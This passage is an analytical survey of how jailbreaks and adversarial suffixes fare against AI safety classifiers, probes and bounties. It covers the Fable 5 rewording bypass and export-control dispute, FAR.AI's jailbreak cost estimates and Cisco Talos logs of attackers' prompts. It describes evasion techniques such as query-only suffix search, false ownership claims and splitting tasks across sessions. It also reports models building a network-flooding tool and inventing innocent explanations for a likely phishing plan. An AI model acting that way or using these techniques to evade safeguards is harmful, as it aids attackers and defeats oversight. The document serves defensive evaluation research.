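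The classifiers increased computation by an estimated 23.7%. Nearly all of the increase came from the input classifier, because the average prompt in a sample of real traffic had about 19,300 tokens, including earlier messages and documents, while the average answer had about 600. The output classifier, which seems most relevant to suffix attacks, therefore added little computation.

Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got past all eight questions, all after the first five days, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's list of the most successful strategies doesn't include optimised suffixes.

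Attacking the demo was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Still, only the prototype that refused 44% of traffic went thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, and participants found one for the more usable system in less than a week.

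### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could sometimes disguise harmful content so that it looked innocent to a classifier reading only the prompt or only the answer. The disguises also distracted the target model, which made it perform worse. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

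Their remedy is the exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt, then keeps checking the answer in small batches of tokens, using the whole conversation as context. The existing input classifiers could do this without special training. However, the new design used 50% more compute than the old one because a larger model had to check the answers.

Unlike a classifier that reads only the answer, an exchange classifier also reads any suffix in the prompt, so an attacker has a direct way to influence its verdict on the answer. But it also reads the plain request, which makes a harmful answer much easier to recognise. Brown and colleagues' results for Vicuna slightly favour reading the prompt and answer together, but they cover only one small model and one set of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report no suffix test that would show whether this also holds for their classifier.

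To bring the cost down, they put a smaller classifier in front. It checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which makes the decision. The small model costs a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the large model costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

and the small model accounts for 77% of it. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier alone.

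In a cascade like this, both stages have to flag an attack to block it, whereas either filter could block one in the pipeline of input and output filters described in earlier sections. If the first stage flags 99% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches 94%, slightly less than the second stage might have caught alone. An attack that gets past the small first model never reaches the large one. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by setting the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. This was practical because a false alarm at this stage only adds some computation and the user doesn't notice it.

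### Probes on the target model's activations

The final version replaces the small classifier with something cheaper still. While the target model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers, its activations, at every layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score:

z = w · a + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Because the target model has already computed a, the probe needs little more than one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

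Two changes to the training made the probe accurate enough to use. The first was to average z over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't stop an answer. The second addresses the problem with innocent openings. Instead of counting every position equally, the loss gives each one a weight based on its averaged value of z:

weightₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_T))

If an exchange has only three positions, with values of −4, −3 and 2, their weights are 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. If the exchange is harmful, scoring the first two positions as harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's loss, and they may well have been harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the confident false alarm at the third position accounts for nearly all of the loss. This weighting matches how the system works, since a single alarm ends the answer.

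On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two did better than either alone, because the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used to test the combination, which inflates the result somewhat, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

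In the production system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The final decision weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

Anthropic's summary of its new system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, argues that probes are harder to fool because a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. I'm not sure this holds for adversarial suffixes, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found that they work by changing activations. A probe reads the same activations that the suffix disturbs, whereas a separate classifier at least has different weights from the model the attacker optimised against.

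The probe has the advantage of reading all the layers throughout the answer, whereas the studies of suffixes mostly covered the moment before the answer starts. Once the target model is writing harmful instructions, its activations presumably reflect what it is writing, whatever the suffix did at the beginning. Running GCG on an open model with a probe attached would be a fairly easy way to test this.

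### What the red-teaming counts can show

Each new version went through another bounty with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Compute, old design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
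| Old design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the old design's rate of vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are very small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and the exchange classifier had two. If the two designs were equally weak and vulnerabilities turned up at random, the new one would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. Under the same assumptions, the final system would have one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time.

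Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which would happen by luck only about 4% of the time, so reading the prompt and the answer together probably helps. The ranking among the three newer systems is mostly noise. The calculation also ignores that the bounties, questions and target models changed between rounds, and that one talented participant can account for several vulnerabilities.

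Four of the attacks on the old design got the model to answer every question with at least half the detail, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

No participant in the bounty found a jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that answered all the questions as fully as an unguarded model would. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A low count from a bounty therefore shows only that the system is hard to break for the people who take part, at the rewards offered. The final system withstood about 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, but it is unclear from the footnote whether the same experts tried to break it.

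The cost savings are much more certain. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version on its target model.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its verdicts alongside normal operation. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that earlier figure came from 19 extra refusals in a small sample, under different rules. In the later paper's comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. Still, 0.05% is very low, at 500 refusals per million exchanges, some of which were presumably justified.

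### Secret weights and account bans

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its classifiers or of the models they protect, so outsiders can't compute the gradients that GCG needs in its usual form. The next best method, the random search that Wang and colleagues used, needs the probabilities the target model assigns to each possible next token. OpenAI's service provided these, and the search succeeded on up to 100% of attempts with an older version of GPT-3.5, though on none with GPT-4o. Anthropic's service didn't, so the researchers couldn't run the search on Claude.

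An attacker can still develop a suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers, but the strings that Hofer and colleagues copied this way rarely worked on Claude. If the model is guarded, the suffix would also have to transfer to the classifier. Nobody seems to have published a test of that, but there is no obvious reason why it would be easier.

The remaining option is to query the system itself and learn from what it blocks. Each attempt reveals only whether the filter flagged it, which is far less information than a gradient provides. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), showed that an automated search can succeed with only this feedback, which for some time had seemed too little. The search produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers after about 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330.

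This is the closest these classifiers have come to a suffix test, since the search also produces an optimised string, although the string goes before the request. The result suggests that secrecy alone is not enough. Having $330 is not sufficient to repeat the attack, because the method took UK AISI months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added specific countermeasures.

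The institute also had accounts that were exempt from bans, which probably matters more than the price. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper on the method, notes that the search triggers a relatively large number of flags. If 10% of the 660,000 queries were flagged and a company closed any account after 20 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. At the production system's flag rate of 0.05%, someone who makes 1,000 ordinary requests a month would trigger a flag about once every two months, so the company could easily tell ordinary users from the attacker.

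A rule that closes accounts after repeated flags would be more likely to shut out chemists by mistake. At the 3.4% rate that Sharma and colleagues measured for harmless conversations about chemistry, 1,000 requests would produce 34 flags, enough to lose the account. The newer classifiers should flag fewer harmless requests, but a company would still be wise to have a person review the account before closing it. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, which would also help detect an attacker who spreads a suffix search over several accounts.

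Bans work only against searches that have to query the protected system, so they don't stop an attacker from developing a suffix on a private copy of an open guard model.

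## Claude Fable 5, a filtered model in public use

Anthropic's bounties tested its classifiers under rules the company had set. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, with a broader set of classifiers. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning of a way around the classifiers, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. The bypass didn't use an adversarial suffix, but the dispute led Anthropic to publish a lot about how it sets a strict filter and the filter's drawbacks for users.

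### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. According to the models' *System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity classifiers follow the probe-and-classifier design described earlier. Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for Fable 5.1, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

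When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they turn on the fallback. With the fallback, the user gets a somewhat worse answer after a false alarm instead of no answer, so the company can tolerate more false alarms. The filter also only needs to withhold what Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't.

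At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of traffic that its previous system flagged, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers cover a much wider range of topics, including most questions about biology and chemistry.

### A wide safety margin

Cybersecurity is a hard subject for a filter because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

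| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

Anthropic calls the blocked part of the third category the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

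An invented example shows how a margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives ordinary debugging a score of 0.1, a search for simple flaws 0.4 and a request for ransomware 0.9. If the threshold is 0.7, a rewording that lowers every score by 0.3 gets the ransomware request through. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps that request blocked even after the rewording, which then gets only the search for simple flaws through. However, the lower threshold also blocks everyone who asks for such a search in plain words.

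A margin works only against attacks that lower a classifier's score moderately. Gao's suffixes reversed even confident verdicts, so a lower threshold might not have stopped them. A margin may be more useful for Fable 5's classifiers, because nobody outside Anthropic has their weights.

### Tests before the release

The system card covers several attempts to break the cyber safeguards, but none of the attempts it describes used GCG or another gradient-optimised suffix. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single requests and got no harmful answers, but the card doesn't list the jailbreaks.

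The company Trajectory Labs ran the closest test to a suffix attack. It spent about five days trying to apply Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that had beaten Anthropic's earlier classifiers, to Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. Five days is short, given how long others needed to reproduce this method.

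The public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates at around 1,000 hours of work. It produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task, and no universal ones. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic acknowledges that they couldn't connect their own software to the model or rewind a conversation after a block. An automated suffix search needs to try thousands of small variations on the same prompt, so participants could hardly have run one.

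UK AISI made faster progress, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably for a whole one. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

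In a static test, the safeguards also flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for a web browser's code. The flag came after 27 turns on average. The early steps of writing an exploit probably look much like ordinary debugging, so a filter may need to process a good deal of the work before it can distinguish the two.

### The bypass and the export controls

Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the controls. After their report reached the government, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12 that it would need a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all users.

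The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic isn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they worded the request as ordinary repair work. The researchers then turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps.

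The bypass was a change of wording that any programmer might make by accident. The prompt contained no gibberish for a perplexity filter to find and no plainly harmful request for a guard model to recognise. A suffix attack, by contrast, leaves the harmful request in plain text, so a classifier could easily stop one and miss the other. The Amazon report is therefore not evidence either way about whether Fable 5's classifiers stop suffix attacks.

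The absence of a suffix also doesn't mean much, because people looking for a bypass will usually try rewording their request first. Rewording takes a minute, while searching for a suffix that works on a model with secret weights takes a lot of queries and skill.

The purple experiments' distinction between defining harmful output and enforcing the definition fits this case well. A suffix attack is a failure of enforcement, since everyone agrees that the answer is harmful, but here the parties disagreed about the definition. Moussouris wrote that helping someone repair code and test the repair "is not a guardrail bypass" but the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders.

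### What each side argued

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. Officials told Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported, and were not persuaded by its reply that other models could do the same. They also objected to the company's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

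Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It argued that recalling a model for this reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. It later tested the claim that other models were just as capable, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws.

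The same post adds that in one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Still, producing exploit code fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work, because Anthropic itself lists exploit development among the things the classifiers should block.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers little help, but it is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers had chosen flaws that were known or planted. It matters more whether the same wording would have led Fable 5 to find difficult flaws that no other public model can find. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no such capabilities, but describes no test of this in its posts.

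### The demand to block every jailbreak

Five days after the controls began, Lowell (2026) reported a much broader demand in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*. Officials told WIRED that before Anthropic could release Fable 5 again, it would have to ensure that nobody could get around the model's safeguards. Security experts said this can't be done.

The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* makes the same objection and argues that what matters is how serious a breach is and how quickly the company responds. More than 100 security experts and executives, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued mainly that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but other models are too, so the controls took a tool away from defenders and did little to limit attackers.

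The impossibility theorems described earlier give the experts some support, but the practical evidence is stronger. UK AISI needed only hours to get single answers past the safeguards Anthropic considered its strongest ever. The government seems to have eventually accepted the experts' view, since it lifted the controls on June 30 while Anthropic was still writing that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

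### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which was part of the trouble. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin, where requests are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

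After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many different targets or tasks does it work?
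- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise but not lower the level that the sum gives. If Anthropic is right that other public models could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding would be a CJS-0, however easy it was to use.

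The first question makes severity depend on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a reasonable way to measure added risk, but it means that jailbreaks of a company's models get lower severity ratings whenever its competitors release stronger models with weaker filters.

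On this scale, a universal suffix would score high for breadth and for ease of use, since anyone who has the string can paste it in. It would score low for availability while its discoverer kept it secret, then get the full score once someone posted it online. Its severity score could therefore rise overnight without any change to the model or the filter.

### The new classifier and its false positives

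Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier trained on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well it handles new techniques. In the purple experiments, training on known attacks failed against new ones.

Moussouris predicted in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could block the technique, but she was right about the harm to defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gives no rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that defenders do such work every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos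 5.

The biology classifier, by contrast, became less strict. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model before it had a more precise filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, to allow more harmless uses, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms should now rarely notice the filter, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

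The 85% drop suggests that most of the original fallbacks were false alarms, or at least requests that Anthropic no longer considers worth blocking. The company checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't publish detection rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the narrower filter is easier to get past.

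## Attack costs and attackers' logs from public systems

Companies rarely publish enough about their filters for outsiders to check them, but anyone can attack a public system and record what the attack costs. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, did this in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000. They left out optimised suffixes, so the test mainly shows how well easier methods work.

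### How FAR.AI tested the models

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some wrap the harmful request in a story or an unfinished document. Others add a claim of authority, encode the text or send a follow-up message. There are over 100 million valid ways to combine them. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

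The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Language models generated most of them, and the researchers selected and refined the final set. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

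| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost, random combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok in at least one domain, but none was universal for biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it says a $58 attack on Grok worked "across every domain we tested".

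The counts may be too low, because the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successful attacks in a sample that people had labelled. If they missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count. Grading errors probably don't explain the zeros, because people who checked 200 randomly chosen responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, found no successful attacks.

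### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 is the amount spent on random combinations divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI therefore spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The $58 covers only the model's fees and applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first success. Their imagined attacker tries each combination on eight requests and extends the test to 103 if at least half succeed. In simplified form,

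cost = c × (8 + 95s) × n × r

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the short test, and n is the number of combinations the attacker expects to go through. The last factor, r, raises the cost when most of the successful combinations are variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate chances of finding a successful combination.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.03, 10% of combinations pass the short test, the attacker expects to try 50 combinations, and r is 4. With an average of 17.5 attempts per combination, the cost is 0.03 × 17.5 × 50 × 4, or $105. Running all 103 attempts on every combination would cost $618.

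By this method, a universal jailbreak in domains other than biology costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Individual figures depend heavily on the method. For Grok's cyber domain, FAR.AI's announcement gives $24, while the search estimate is $206. But the models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

The $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound on the expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI found none in 1,000 random combinations, which would happen only about 5% of the time if 0.3% of combinations were universal jailbreaks. It can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is lower, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 combinations, though a lucky attacker could succeed sooner.

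I wouldn't put much weight on the exact floor of $14,200. It is the same wherever the researchers found nothing, including Grok's biology domain, even though the price of an attempt should differ between models. It is also the same whether or not the attacker uses the short test, which cut the other estimates by roughly 80 to 90%.

More importantly, the floor applies only to attackers who draw combinations from this collection. The queries for UK AISI's automated search against Anthropic's earlier classifiers cost about $330, although the method took months to develop. A high cost for static attacks therefore doesn't show that an optimised string would be expensive to find.

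### Filters and refusal training

FAR.AI attacked each system as a whole, so its results don't show whether a filter or the target model's refusal training stopped an attack. It also measured how often each company's system blocked the same requests before the model wrote anything, but only without a jailbreak. Fable 5 blocked all of them. The table gives the average block rates for the other three models and the search estimates for the two that FAR.AI broke.

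| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok 4.5, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 90% | 99% | Over $14,200 | 82% | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Gemini and Grok resisted the attacks only in biology, where their systems also blocked most plain requests. This is consistent with input filters having stopped the attacks, but the companies may also have put more work into refusal training for biology. In The Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that all the developers had started with biology and that safeguards take about a year to become reasonably robust.

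GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a system can resist these attacks without blocking many requests before the model starts writing. It blocked only 1% of plain chemical requests at that stage, yet no combination was a universal jailbreak for chemistry. The model's own refusals or later filters must have stopped the rest.

Grok's chemistry result suggests that the jailbreaks got past an input filter. The system blocked about 28 of the 72 plain requests, and a jailbreak counts as universal only if it succeeds on at least 54. If the filter had blocked the same 28 under attack, no jailbreak could have succeeded on more than 44. Blocking varies somewhat between runs, but probably not enough to explain a gap of ten requests.

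Testing the same model with and without its filters separates the effects of model and filters more directly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a comparison for OpenAI's November model. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received one version with the biological classifiers switched off and others with full safeguards. On a set of requests about evading screening, an early version without classifiers rarely refused, while every version with full safeguards refused every request, so the classifiers apparently accounted for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused every request in the set even without the classifiers.

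A company that tests only its complete system could easily miss a weakness like this. The early version looked safe from outside, but the model would have done little to stop an attack that got past the classifiers. An attacker's suffix would then only have to get past the classifiers, without also having to make the target model comply.

If Gleave could have only one safeguard, he would choose another kind of filter, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they respond, and he finds that jailbroken models still tend to mention the harmful thing they are about to do.

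Reasoning could also make GCG suffixes harder to use. GCG optimises a suffix to produce an agreeing opening directly after the prompt, but a reasoning model first writes a long passage that the attacker can't choose and often can't see. In Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.8 percentage points. This gives some indirect support, but those attacks didn't use suffixes, so the effect on GCG may be quite different in size.

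### The missing suffixes and newer models

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI excluded every method that repeatedly adjusts an attack to a particular model, such as GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking. They acknowledge that these methods can work well against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but left them for later because each needs its own expensive search.

That is a good reason not to run a new search for every request, but a universal suffix needs only one search. Adding a few published suffixes to the prompts would have cost little more. They would probably have failed, because copied GCG strings rarely worked on the leading models in Hofer and colleagues' tests, but the leaderboard would then have included at least a static test of suffixes.

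The results also date from two weeks in the summer of 2026. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, shortly after the model returned from suspension. FAR.AI also tested three older models and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Grok 4.5 was no safer overall than Grok 4.3, although the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found for Grok 4.3 no longer worked.

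Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes newer models. In December 2026, its tests of chemical and biological safeguards covered 54 models. The tests use jailbreaks of one or more messages and measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Two of GCG's inventors, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, co-founded Gray Swan. The company has a commercial interest because it also sells a guardrail product, according to Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed them.

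| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because one harmful answer is much easier to get than a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of a domain. Even at a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a system that bans accounts might stop the attacker before the hundredth attempt.

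In Gray Swan's public contest in November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts. Of these attempts, 2.8% succeeded, and only 1,179 participants had any success. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The overall rates don't separate optimised strings from handwritten prompts, so they don't show whether suffixes did better or worse than other attacks.

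Safeguards can also change without a new model name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. Google describes changing its classifiers and model to protect Gemini from further misuse. A suffix that worked in July may therefore fail in December on a system with the same name, and July test results may be out of date.

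### What attackers typed

The best public evidence about real attackers comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. It analysed prompt histories and other files from computers running AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers had accidentally exposed these files online and had mostly used closed models.

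Talos found that attackers often just claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, or described the work as a hacking competition or bug bounty research. The models commonly accepted these claims without proof. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

In one case, a model built software to flood a network with traffic for a person who supposedly wanted to test the protection of a home network. The model began to object as signs appeared that the person controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then the basic tool already worked. A filter that recognises harm only after many messages also acts too late, unless the early steps are useless by themselves.

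Another person wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first labelled the plan "phishing-adjacent". It reversed that judgement after the person claimed the addresses belonged to former users of his own service, and it invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

Some attackers split a risky project across several sessions and files, a tactic Glukhov and colleagues warned about in 2023. One group built a platform that hid the purpose of the work from its AI agents by giving them neutral instructions instead of openly malicious ones, so the agents carried it out. A guard model that checked only those instructions would have had little to detect.

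Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection, which seems to conflict with FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The types of request explain much of the difference. FAR.AI used requests that were harmful in the judgement of experts or from their plain wording, and it avoided ones with an ordinary legitimate use. The attackers in the logs mostly asked for programming work that a security professional might also request.

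The logs are also a skewed sample. They come from people careless enough to leave their files exposed, and people who can run a suffix search may be better at hiding their files. Projects that made progress probably left more files than those that ended at the first refusal. The case studies can't show how often each approach failed, or which prompts people use when seeking biological or chemical weapons.

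### Why suffixes seem to be rare

If filters were the reason that suffixes are missing from the logs, the logs should contain failed attempts. Talos reports no elaborate techniques, successful or not. Attackers might have heard that suffixes no longer work and never tried them, but the people in these logs met so little resistance that they hardly needed to consider suffixes.

A better explanation for the logs is that attackers have easier methods. An attacker can falsely claim ownership in one sentence, with no technical skill. When such a claim fails, continuing the conversation often helps. In Cisco's tests, the success rate rose from 2.2% with a single message to 11.2% with several on Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4. The longer attacks did worse on some models, but the two methods' success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points on eight of the 15 models.

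Attackers can also switch models. Talos saw one attacker abandon a model that refused and move to an uncensored one, which did the task. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open model, according to the interview with Gleave. GCG is easiest to run on open models, but someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which makes a suffix unnecessary.

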